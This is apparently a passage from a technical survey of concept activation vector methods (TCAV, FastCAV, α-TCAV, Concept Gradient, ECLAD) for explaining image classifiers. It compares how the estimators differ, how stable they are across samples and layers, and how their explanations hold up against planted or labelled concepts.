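Suppose stripes raise a layer's first activation by 1 and don't change the second, while brightness raises both by the same amount. Three random pictures of different brightness have activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and three striped ones have (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4).

The difference of means is (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0), which is exactly the change that stripes cause in the activations. The SVM gives a different direction. The first activation minus the second is 0 for every random picture and 1 for every striped one, so the margin between the two groups is widest in the direction (1, −1), and the CAV, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71). The second activation doesn't respond to stripes, but it measures brightness, so subtracting it removes the brightness from the first.

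If the logit is a₁ + 2a₂, its gradient is (1, 2), and adding stripes at constant brightness raises the logit by 1. The sensitivity along the difference of means is also 1, but along the SVM's CAV it is 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71. The TCAV score is therefore 1 with the difference of means and 0 with the SVM.

The SVM is still the better detector. It classifies all six pictures correctly, while the difference of means, with a threshold halfway between the averages, gets only four right. A user who checked the accuracy of both CAVs would prefer the one with the wrong sign. But if the striped pictures were also brighter by 1 on average, the difference of means would become (2, 1) and mix brightness into the concept, while the SVM's arrow would stay the same.

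Schmalwasser and colleagues relate the two kinds of recipe through a classical formula, Fisher's discriminant, in which the CAV is proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r)

Here μ_c and μ_r are the averages of the concept and random examples, and Σ describes how the activations vary together within each group. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, Σ⁻¹ changes only the length of the CAV, and the formula reduces to the difference of means. Correlated noise, such as brightness in the example, turns the CAV away from the direction of the noise. The SVM gives the same CAV as Fisher's formula applied only to the examples that determine the boundary. In layers with far more activations than pictures, most examples help determine it.

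In their 2025 paper *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues add ridge regression, which predicts the labels 1 (concept) and −1 (random) from the activations and penalises large weights. With a strong penalty, the correction for correlated noise disappears, and the weights become nearly proportional to the sum of the concept examples minus the sum of the random ones. If the two groups are equally large, this vector points in the same direction as the difference of means. In the striped example it is (9, 6) − (6, 6) = (3, 0), which has the same direction as (1, 0). The pattern CAV, FastCAV and strongly penalised ridge regression are therefore practically the same method, so their agreement is not evidence that the direction they share is right. The result doesn't cover SVMs or logistic regression.

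### Closer to the other method than to itself

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with the SVM on image networks, using 60 concept pictures and 60 random pictures per CAV and 30 draws of the random pictures. They report that FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster. However, their average times for ResNet50 were 1.1 seconds for FastCAV and 135.4 seconds for the SVM, a difference of about 120 times, which exceeds their reported maximum. For one very large network, the SVM runs would have taken more than four days.

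They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two CAVs, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Network | FastCAV and SVM | FastCAV across draws | SVM across draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

An SVM's CAV is much closer to the FastCAV than to the SVM's own CAV from another draw of pictures. This is possible only if the two estimators were compared on the same pictures each time. Much of their agreement may therefore come from the peculiarities of a single draw, so a cosine of 0.90 between their CAVs doesn't mean that either estimator has found a stable direction. That cosine also corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, which is enough to reverse the sign of a sensitivity when the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the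 CAV.

The SVM varies more partly because its training involves chance. FastCAV has no training, and its concept pictures stayed the same in all 30 draws, so only the average of the random pictures could change its CAV. On chest X-rays, FastCAV also had a higher cosine similarity across draws than an SVM (0.79 versus 0.46), although both separated the examples about equally well.

The final explanations differed less than the CAVs did. For the class "ladybug" in GoogLeNet, both estimators ranked polka dots and stripes above zigzags, and FastCAV's TCAV scores usually varied less between runs. When Schmalwasser and colleagues used each estimator in ACE, stripes were important for "lionfish" with both estimators (TCAV scores of 0.78 and 0.73). These results cover only a few selected classes, so they show that the estimators can be interchangeable but not how often they are.

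### More random pictures, a steadier arrow

Using more random pictures reduces sampling noise. Wenkmann and Garreau define the variability of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its entries, and show that it falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Ten times as many random pictures therefore reduce it to a tenth. For the difference of means, this is because the concept pictures stay fixed, so all the variation comes from the average of N independent random pictures, and the variance of such an average is proportional to 1/N.

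The proof for logistic regression needs more assumptions. Random pictures must surround the average concept picture in every direction of activation space, extreme activations must be rare, and the regression's intercept must shrink at a certain rate as N grows. The proof also assumes that the CAV settles on a fixed direction, so the theorem shows only how fast it does so.

To test the rate, Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They fitted a curve of the form a/N + b, where b is the part of the variability that more pictures don't remove. The table gives their curves for an early layer of ResNet50 and the values those curves imply. If the variability fell exactly as 1/N, the last column would be 30.

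| Recipe | Fitted curve | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7 |
| SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that variability falls approximately as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, for every CAV estimator and type of data. This describes the difference of means fairly well, but for the SVM, the original default, using thirty times as many random pictures removed little more than a third of the variability. Randomness in the SVM's training is a likely reason, because adding random pictures doesn't eliminate it.

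Their definition also leaves out the concept pictures as a source of noise. In *α-TCAV* (May 2026), Schnoor and colleagues treat both the concept pictures and the random pictures as random samples, so the variance of the pattern CAV is the sum of one term for each group. If each group has 60 pictures and a similar spread, adding more random pictures can at most halve the variance. The other half comes from the concept pictures, which are harder to collect.

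### A steady arrow, a jumping score

A sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV, so its variance falls as 1/N if the CAV's does. The variance of the TCAV score doesn't necessarily fall at that rate, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

The simplest example is the network whose logit has stopped rising. At the class inputs the gradient is (0, 0.1), and the exact CAV for concept 1 is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is zero. An estimated CAV will be tilted slightly away from (1, 0).

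| Tilt of the CAV | Estimated CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° up | (0.996, 0.087) | 0.0087 | 1 |
| 0.5° up | (1.000, 0.009) | 0.0009 | 1 |
| 0.5° down | (1.000, −0.009) | −0.0009 | 0 |
| 5° down | (0.996, −0.087) | −0.0087 | 0 |

More random pictures make the tilt smaller but don't make an upward tilt less likely than a downward one. If both are equally likely, the score is 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, however large N is. The score's variance is then 0.25, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

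In a real class, only some inputs are this close to the borderline. As N grows, even a small sensitivity eventually gets a reliable sign, unless it is exactly zero. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the lasting variance of TCAV scores largely to these borderline inputs.

How much this matters depends on the network. At N = 300, the fitted curves imply a standard deviation of about 0.04 for TCAV scores in the early ResNet50 layer with logistic regression, which few users would notice. For a language model that classifies film reviews, the standard deviation is about 0.15 in one layer. For a small network that predicts people's incomes, it is about 0.32 for the concept "male" in one layer when the CAV comes from an SVM. A score with that much variation could easily be 0.3 in one run and 0.9 in the next.

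Borderline inputs probably don't explain all of that last figure. With the difference of means in the same layer of the income network, the standard deviation at N = 300 is only about 0.08, and the curve levels off close to zero. The SVM's direction keeps varying in that layer even with many examples, so the estimator itself seems to cause much of the remaining variance.

Kim and colleagues recommended averaging over many runs, and Wenkmann and Garreau support this for TCAV scores. Averaging over s independent runs divides the variance by s. If the total number of random pictures is limited, Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting it into several sets of modest size. For uses that need a stable CAV, such as removing a concept from a network's activations, they recommend the difference of means with as many random pictures as possible in one run. With either approach, the choice of counterexamples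 can still shift TCAV results.

### Replacing the sign with a curve

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to split the pictures. Each smaller set gives a noisier CAV, which gets the sign wrong more often, so the average drifts towards 0.5. They put all the pictures into one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve:

α-TCAV score = (1/m) Σᵢ Φ(αᵢSᵢ)

Here m is the number of class inputs and Sᵢ is the sensitivity for input i. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and αᵢ sets its steepness. A very steep curve reproduces the ordinary TCAV score, while a very flat one gives 0.5 whatever the sensitivities are.

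They recommend two settings, both based on τᵢ, the standard error of the sensitivity that results from noise in the CAV:

- α† = 1/τᵢ makes each term the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior opinion about its value.
- α* = 1/(τᵢ√(s − 1)) gives the same score on average as splitting the pictures into s sets and averaging the TCAV scores.

The table shows the results of applying their formulas to one input and 500 pictures. The true sensitivity is zero in the neutral case. In the weak case it is 0.1, and the noise in a CAV computed from all 500 pictures gives the estimated sensitivity a standard error of 0.045. SD is the standard deviation between runs.

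| Score | Neutral: average | Neutral: SD | Weak: average | Weak: SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one CAV from 500 pictures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| TCAV, average over 5 CAVs from 100 each | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| α* with s = 5, one CAV | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| α†, one CAV | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

The setting α* matches the average over five CAVs with less variation and only one CAV to compute. It works because the five smaller CAVs scatter around the CAV from all the pictures in a known way, so the curve can calculate the average over that scatter instead of sampling it five times. For a neutral input, the variance is between 33 and 36 per cent lower, depending on s. (The first version of the paper used a different S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−αS)), and put the reduction at roughly 50 per cent.)

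The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Anyone who keeps the ordinary sign count should still average over several CAVs, because a single CAV gives the largest possible variance for a neutral input. Putting all the pictures into one CAV makes sense when used with the curve.

However, neither setting removes the variance of a neutral input, because both curves become steeper as τᵢ shrinks, which cancels the gain from a more accurate CAV. The table's neutral figures would be the same with 50,000 pictures, and for α† a neutral input's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only a curve of fixed steepness would reliably bring the score to 0.5, but its result would depend on the scale of the activations.

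The theory also makes assumptions that real layers satisfy only approximately. The proof that α* never varies more than averaging requires a difference-of-means CAV, independent and normally distributed activations, and sets of equal size. It also requires the true value of τᵢ, which users must estimate.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on photographs of birds, with ten attributes as concepts and ten species as classes. They used 40, 160 or 400 pictures per CAV and drew 250 CAVs for each setting. At every size, the ordinary TCAV score varied most and α* varied least, even less than the average over five CAVs. The rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations close to 1 between α* and the five-CAV average and between α† and ordinary TCAV. The curve therefore mainly makes each score more repeatable and rarely changes which concept comes first.

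They judged accuracy by comparing the scores with signs from a CAV based on a much larger set of birds. α† matched these signs best when the large set pooled all species. When they instead compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, α* was generally the safer choice. The two reference CAVs sometimes differed considerably in how often they showed a concept having a positive effect, and no method of handling sampling noise can determine which of them represents the attribute.

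### When the concept isn't a straight line

All these methods assume that a single direction represents the concept everywhere in the layer. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Concept Gradient*. Suppose a concept's strength is c = a₁² + a₂², which grows with distance from the origin. The concept then increases fastest to the right at (1, 0), upwards at (0, 1) and to the left at (−1, 0), so no single CAV describes all three.

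Concept Gradient trains a second network to predict the concept's strength c, usually by fine-tuning a copy of the original. At each input, it combines the gradient of c with the gradient of the logit y:

Concept Gradient = (∇c · ∇y) / |∇c|²

This estimates how much the logit changes per unit of the concept. If the logit is y = a₁, the result is 0.5 at (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and −0.5 at (−1, 0). When the concept is a straight direction, ∇c is the same everywhere and the result is TCAV's sensitivity times a positive factor, so the signs and the TCAV score are identical.

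Bai and colleagues first tested the method on a small network trained on an invented formula, y = 0.36c₀ + 0.23c₁, in which each concept is a sine curve of one input. The correct sensitivities are therefore 0.36 and 0.23 at every input. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs in three layers. This comparison probably exaggerates the error caused by assuming that a concept follows a straight direction. Sensitivity to a CAV of length one isn't measured per unit of the concept, so it could miss the correct values even if that assumption were true.

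The larger test used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. It measured the share of a bird's labelled attributes that appeared among the 30 each method scored highest.

| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| ResNet50 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The gap is large, but the labels list the attributes a bird has, which may not be the ones the network uses to recognise it. If a network identified a species by its bill alone, a faithful explanation would score badly for leaving out the breast.

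Another result from Bai and colleagues reinforces this doubt. Concept Gradient can also score all the attributes jointly, so that each score describes a change in one attribute while the others stay constant. In Inception-v3, the joint scores found 31 per cent of the labelled attributes, barely more than the 27 per cent expected from picking 30 of the 112 at random. Bai and colleagues prefer to score each attribute separately because the results match the human labels better. But separate scores give an attribute credit for others that tend to occur with it. If y = x₀ + x₁, and the concepts are x₀ and x₀ + 0.1x₁, the separate scores are 1 and about 1.09. The joint scores are −9 and 10, because raising x₀ while the second concept stays constant requires lowering x₁ by ten times as much. Both pairs are correct for the change they describe, and the bird labels can't show which change the network's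 user should care about.

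## Changing the example images or the layer

Wenkmann and Garreau showed that drawing more random images makes a CAV more stable, but only when the collection of concept images and the layer stay the same. If a user takes the concept images from another collection, or the activations from an earlier layer, the new CAV may be very different from the old one.

### One network, two collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They did so twice, taking the concept examples first from ADE20k (19,733 images) and then from Pascal (10,103 images), two datasets in which people have labelled objects and their parts.

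One kind of explanation used a weighted list of concepts to predict the network's answer from a picture's labels. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labelled pictures came from ADE20k, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also among the top concepts for "corn field". Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images but in only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

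They also tested NetDissect, a method that names single neurons after the concepts that activate them most strongly. Of 123 neurons, 60 (69 according to the appendix) got very different names from the two datasets. One neuron was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

For TCAV, they compared the concept directions but not the scores. The two CAVs for each concept, one from each dataset, had an average cosine of about 0.08 over 32 concepts. In this 512-activation layer, two random directions would have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09 about 95% of the time. Yet both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well within their own dataset, so checking their accuracy there would not have revealed the mismatch.

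Some of this gap may come from the estimator. Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression, and they don't report the cosine between CAVs from two halves of the same dataset. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' tests, SVM directions also varied widely between draws of random pictures, though their average cosines were never as low as 0.08. But the datasets also differ in content. Pascal's bedroom pictures, for instance, tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

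Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. They suggest measuring the resemblance by retraining the network's last layer on the probe dataset to reproduce the network's own predictions. In their test, the retrained layer matched 75.7 per cent of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

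Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes. They therefore doubted that a network detects toilets and infers from them that the room is a bathroom, as a reader will assume if an explanation relates "bathroom" to "toilet". They measured learnability by normalised average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above pictures without it, and which adjusts for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. In a dataset of birds, it was 2.3 per cent for attributes and 65.9 per cent for species.

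They then looked at the five concepts that IBD rated most important for each of ten scenes. (IBD splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concept directions.) Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they explained, including all five for "bathroom" and all five for "kitchen".

Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are learnable, which seems too strict. A network could combine weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into a confident "bathroom" prediction without detecting any of them reliably. The comparison also favours the classes, because the scene network was trained on them directly, while each concept got only a linear classifier on another network's features. Using features from a scene network instead made no significant difference. Hard-to-learn concepts are still a practical problem, because their CAVs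 may well point towards whatever usually accompanies them.

Their study of 125 crowd workers tested how many concepts people can handle. Each worker in the concept groups got a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present in a picture. The worker then saw the resulting scores for four classes and guessed which class the network had chosen. Another group saw ten example pictures per class instead.

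| Result | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts that people found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct guesses of the network's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The workers also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how often each one matched the network. 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent preferred 64. The recommended limit of 32 is based mainly on these preferences. Workers guessed correctly almost as often with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody attempted the task with 64, so the study doesn't show where explanations stop being useful. Developers debugging a model might also accept longer lists than crowd workers do.

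### Why the next layer may have no equivalent direction

*Explaining Explainability* examines three properties of CAVs, beginning with their inconsistency across layers. Let f be the part of the network between two layers, v₁ a direction in the first layer and v₂ a direction in the second. The two directions are equivalent if adding v₁ in the first layer always has the same effect as adding v₂ in the second:

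f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for all activations a

Many networks contain a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose f is only this step and v₁ adds 2 to one activation.

| Activation | After ReLU | After adding 2, then ReLU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change depends on the starting activation, so no single v₂ can reproduce it. For a differentiable f, the researchers prove that equivalent directions exist only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats whenever the activations move by v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form by accident. The researchers also searched for the best match to a "striped" CAV in the next layer of a ResNet50, and some error always remained.

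However, two layers can give the same TCAV score without full equivalence, because the score is just the share of inputs with positive sensitivity. Only experiments can show how often the scores conflict.

The researchers built Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn images with four objects each. In the standard version, each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures. The classes are combinations of two or three of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "solid red squares", and an image can belong to several classes. A small network learned the classes with 99.98 per cent accuracy, so their definitions indicate which concepts it should rely on. The researchers can also control which properties occur together.

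For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" counted in favour of the class at one layer and against it at the next, although both layers encoded shapes accurately. Nothing in the class definition makes a cross evidence for the class. In a ResNet50 trained on photographs, stripes counted in favour of "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but appeared to have no effect at earlier layers.

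Such conflicts occurred in a minority of cases. The researchers scored each pair of concept and class from 0, if the layers split evenly between the two sides of neutral, to 1, if all layers fell on the same side. The average score was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for the ResNet50. At least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the majority in 23 per cent of cases for Elements and 14 per cent for the ResNet50.

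Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) measured in *E-TCAV* how quickly agreement declines with distance from the last hidden layer. Their agreement score is 1 minus the average difference between the TCAV scores of two layers. The table shows this score for stripes and several animal classes in a ResNet50.

| Blocks before the last hidden layer | SVM | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
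| 2 | 0.932 | 0.662 |
| 3 | 0.795 | 0.631 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.443 | 0.244 |

An agreement of 0.244 means that the scores differ by 0.756 on average, so the earlier layer mostly gives the opposite result. Agreement also depends on the estimator. Here the layers agreed less when the vectors were computed with the difference of means than with the SVM, but in most of the tests on other datasets they agreed more.

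Aslam and colleagues propose using the last hidden layer as a fast substitute for the few layers before it, where agreement is mostly above 0.75. This isn't always safe, since in one network trained on faces, the layer just before it had an agreement of only 0.200 with the difference of means.

Layers can also be forced to agree. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) merged the CAVs from all layers into one and trained the merging step to reduce the variation in TCAV scores between layers. For the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. Because the training rewards agreement, closer agreement is not evidence that the scores are more accurate. In MobileNetV2, the average score for "zebra" before merging was higher for zigzags (0.618) than for stripes (0.601), which is a doubtful order. After merging, the layers agreed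 more closely, but zigzags still scored higher (0.628 against 0.600).

### Red triangles, stripes on the left and skin lesions

The second property in *Explaining Explainability* is entanglement, in which the CAV for one concept also represents another. The researchers trained networks on three simplified versions of Elements. Colour and shape were independent in the first version, only triangles could be red in the second, and red and triangle always occurred together in the third. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

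For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in the first network, but in the second "red" did too. The researchers call the score for "red" misleading because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. As with Schrouff and colleagues' coloured bars, perfect accuracy doesn't rule out an effect on the logit. Every red object in the second network's training images was a triangle, so colour was a valid clue. Recolouring a striped triangle and recording the logit would show whether colour affects it.

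The third property is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the probe images. A CAV for a convolutional layer has a part for every position in the grid, and the length of each part shows how much that position can contribute to the sensitivity. When the researchers used probe images with stripes only on the left, the parts on the left were longest. They then trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while "stripes on the right" often didn't differ significantly from random directions. Visual-TCAV's pooled CAV averages over the grid, so it couldn't make this distinction.

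The researchers recommend computing CAVs at several layers, checking whether the CAVs of related concepts are as similar as expected, and plotting the lengths by position. They also warn that a high TCAV score may come from an entangled concept.

They tried this advice on a ResNet50 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random images as counterexamples, the classifiers for medical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using images labelled as lacking the concept raised this to between 60 and 75 per cent. But opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often had the most similar CAVs. The two vessel CAVs are probably similar because both partly encode whether a lesion has visible vessels.

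The problem was not visible in the TCAV scores. They were much the same with either set of counterexamples, and many were consistent across layers. Irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. The researchers still concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

### Detecting horses without pictures of horses

High accuracy wouldn't have guaranteed good CAVs either. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained CAVs for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet50. For "horse", they trained an ordinary classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected horse-free pictures that this classifier had wrongly classified as containing horses, and trained a second classifier to distinguish them from other horse-free pictures.

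The second classifiers detected the real concepts in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary classifiers. The two CAVs for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", by comparison, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary CAVs rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept, such as pasture around a horse. The accuracies support this, but the cosine is weaker evidence because the first classifier was used to select the pictures for the second, and pictures that it mistakes for horses tend to lie in the direction of its CAV. Some of these pictures may also have shown animals that share real features with horses.

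The concept maps for "building" often marked the upper corners of the picture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the CAV responds to sky because it indicates an outdoor scene. They didn't test this, and they note that a sky detector should mark all of the sky.

They propose three ways to measure whether a CAV represents the intended concept:

- Hard accuracy is the classifier's accuracy after each picture's background has given way to a random image without the concept.
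- The segmentation score is the share of a concept map's positive values that fall inside the object's outline.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the activations move along the CAV when the picture changes but the concept stays, for example when the picture is a mirror image. The best value is 1.

They used these measures to compare classifiers trained on labels for whole pictures with probes trained on segmentation masks, which outline the object. The mask-trained probes learn a direction whose concept map matches the outline. The pooled versions don't use position, and neither does Visual-TCAV's CAV.

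| Recipe for the CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation masks | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Segmentation masks, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

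Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the ordinary classifier loses most of its advantage over chance with new backgrounds. The probes trained on masks lose less but start lower, and the best hard accuracy is only 0.607. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for part of the drop.

The other two measures are less useful for judging which recipe is best. The masks should raise the segmentation score because the probes train on almost the same task. Robustness would be close to 1 even for a random direction, because in a layer with about 100,000 activations, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to any given change.

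Despite these differences, the recipes led to similar TCAV scores for "dog". With each, moving towards "dog" raised the predictions for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time and most other predictions about half the time. The layer mattered more, and at several late layers the dog breeds didn't stand out from the other classes.

### Important concepts that aren't in the picture

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tests explanations of single pictures against human labels. It covers only post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which measure how strongly a picture matches each CAV in a list and predict the class from a weighted sum of these values. The researchers built one from a ResNet-18 with 112 bird attributes. An attribute's importance for a picture is its value multiplied by its weight for the predicted species.

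The concept existence metric is the share of the most important attributes that are labelled as present in the picture. The top attribute was present in 49.3 per cent of all test pictures and in 55.4 per cent of those the model classified correctly. In one picture where it was missing, the top attribute was "white throat" but the bird was an American redstart with a black throat. For the top five attributes, the share was 41.2 per cent across all test pictures.

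When the researchers ranked the attributes by value alone, the top one was present in 84.3 per cent of pictures. The CAVs therefore detected attributes fairly well, and absent attributes entered the explanations mainly through the weights. Citing an absent attribute can be correct. If both its value and its weight are negative, their product is positive, so the lack of a white throat, for example, counts as evidence for the species. De Santis and colleagues' network similarly recognised zebras by the absence of letters, and a correct account of that rule would count as wrong under the existence metric.

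The concept location metric checks whether the brightest region of the concept map contains the centre of the right body part. For the top attribute, the region contained it 13.3 per cent of the time when it covered a twelfth of the picture, 33.4 per cent when it covered a quarter and 59.0 per cent when it covered half. Regions placed at random would score about 8, 25 and 50 per cent if body parts could be anywhere. A map that marked the whole bird would also beat these random scores, so the results are little evidence that the maps locate individual parts.

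### Separating the data from the method

Two methods that use the same flawed CAV will tend to agree on the same error, as in the example of the red and green bars. If a CAV for "building" partly represents sky, both methods could wrongly rate buildings as important to "airliner", because photographs of airliners often show sky.

If two research groups use different example images, their concept rankings may conflict only because their CAVs differ. For example, one group might compute TCAV scores from ADE20k while the other computes attributions from Pascal. Applying both formulas to both sets of CAVs would show whether the images or the formulas cause the conflict. The same test works when the groups use different layers.

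None of these studies tests combinations of scoring formulas and probe datasets in this way. Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the dataset but compared directions instead of TCAV scores. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues varied the layer and the method for computing the CAV, but used TCAV as the only importance score.

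## Planting the answer in synthetic data (ACE, ConceptSHAP and ECLAD compared)

Applying each formula to each set of example images can show why two explanations conflict, but not which is right. Researchers can test that by building the answer into the data, as Kim and colleagues did with captions and Yeh and colleagues did with coloured shapes. Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) used planted answers to compare their own concept discovery method, ECLAD (Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors), with ACE and ConceptSHAP. They objected that earlier tests either needed people to judge the concepts or compared concepts with labels for whole images. A concept can occur in the same images as a label without referring to the same part of them, so their test compares pixels instead of whole-image labels.

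### Letters, plus signs and backgrounds

The simplest dataset, AB, has two classes. Images in class A contain a letter A filled with a cork texture, and images in class B contain a green letter B. Every image also contains a plus sign and a textured background, which are unrelated to the class. The program that generates the images also stores a mask of the pixels each component covers. A good discovery method should find concepts on the letters and rate them as important, and rate any concepts on the plus sign or background as unimportant.

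Five more datasets vary the task:

- ABplus adds more distracting symbols.
- Big-Small uses the same blue B in both classes, 100 pixels high in one and 40 in the other.
- CO contrasts a C with an O, which differ only on the right-hand side.
- colorGB depends on whether any letter is blue.
- isA contrasts the letter A with the letters B to H.

Each dataset has 200 images per class. Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained five architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and VGG16) on each dataset with 20 random seeds, for a total of 600 networks. They added two sets of industrial photographs with marked defects.

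### How ECLAD finds and scores concepts

ECLAD doesn't use a CAV. Its concepts are points in activation space, and a pixel belongs to whichever point is nearest.

To find these points, ECLAD takes the activations of four layers spread through the network. It enlarges every grid of activations to the size of the image and stacks the results, so each pixel gets a list of numbers, called its local aggregated descriptor. The numbers from early layers reflect edges and textures, and those from late layers reflect larger shapes. ECLAD then groups the descriptors with k-means, processing two images (100,352 pixels) at a time, and returns ten cluster centres as the concepts. To make a concept map for a new image, it assigns each pixel to the nearest centre. Unlike ACE, it doesn't use segments or grey surrounds.

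Posada-Moreno and colleagues also tried single layers. An early layer gave mostly edges, while a late one missed the distracting symbols and gave concepts that extended beyond the letters. The number of clusters also mattered, since five clusters put the distracting symbols into a single concept, while 50 split the letter B into its centre and its surroundings, though both parts kept a high importance.

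The importance score starts from gradients. For one class, ECLAD takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each of the four layers, then enlarges and stacks the gradients in the same way as the activations. The dot product of a pixel's gradients with its descriptor is the pixel's sensitivity s, which amounts to gradient times input added up over four layers. ECLAD then compares images of the class with all other images:

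contrast = (average s of the concept's pixels in images of the class) − (average s of its pixels in other images)

Suppose the pixels on the letter A have an average sensitivity of 1.6 for class A and don't occur in class B. The pixels on the plus sign average 0.5 in class A and 0.4 in class B. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives contrasts of 1.6 and 0.1. ECLAD keeps each concept's largest contrast over the classes and divides it by the largest contrast of any concept, so the letter gets an importance of 1 and the plus sign about 0.06. The subtraction removes anything that raises the score equally on every image. But because ECLAD takes the gradient only at the image itself, it would miss a concept whose effect has levelled off, as TCAV did in the network with the capped logit.

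### Representation and importance correctness

Two measures quantify the comparison with the masks, both using a distance between a concept map and a component's mask. To calculate this distance, Posada-Moreno and colleagues measure how far each pixel in either one is from the nearest pixel in the other, add up these distances for each image, and average the sums over all images.

If a component covers pixels 3 to 5 in a single row, a concept on pixels 4 to 6 has a distance of 2, because pixels 3 and 6 each lie one step from the other region. A concept on pixels 6 to 8 has a distance of 12, and one on pixels 9 to 11 has a distance of 30. A measure of overlap would give 0 for both of the last two. Posada-Moreno and colleagues wanted to credit concepts that fall close to a component, because a useful concept can lie beside its component. In one network trained to tell C from O, a concept covered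 the gap on the right of the C, where the letter has no pixels.

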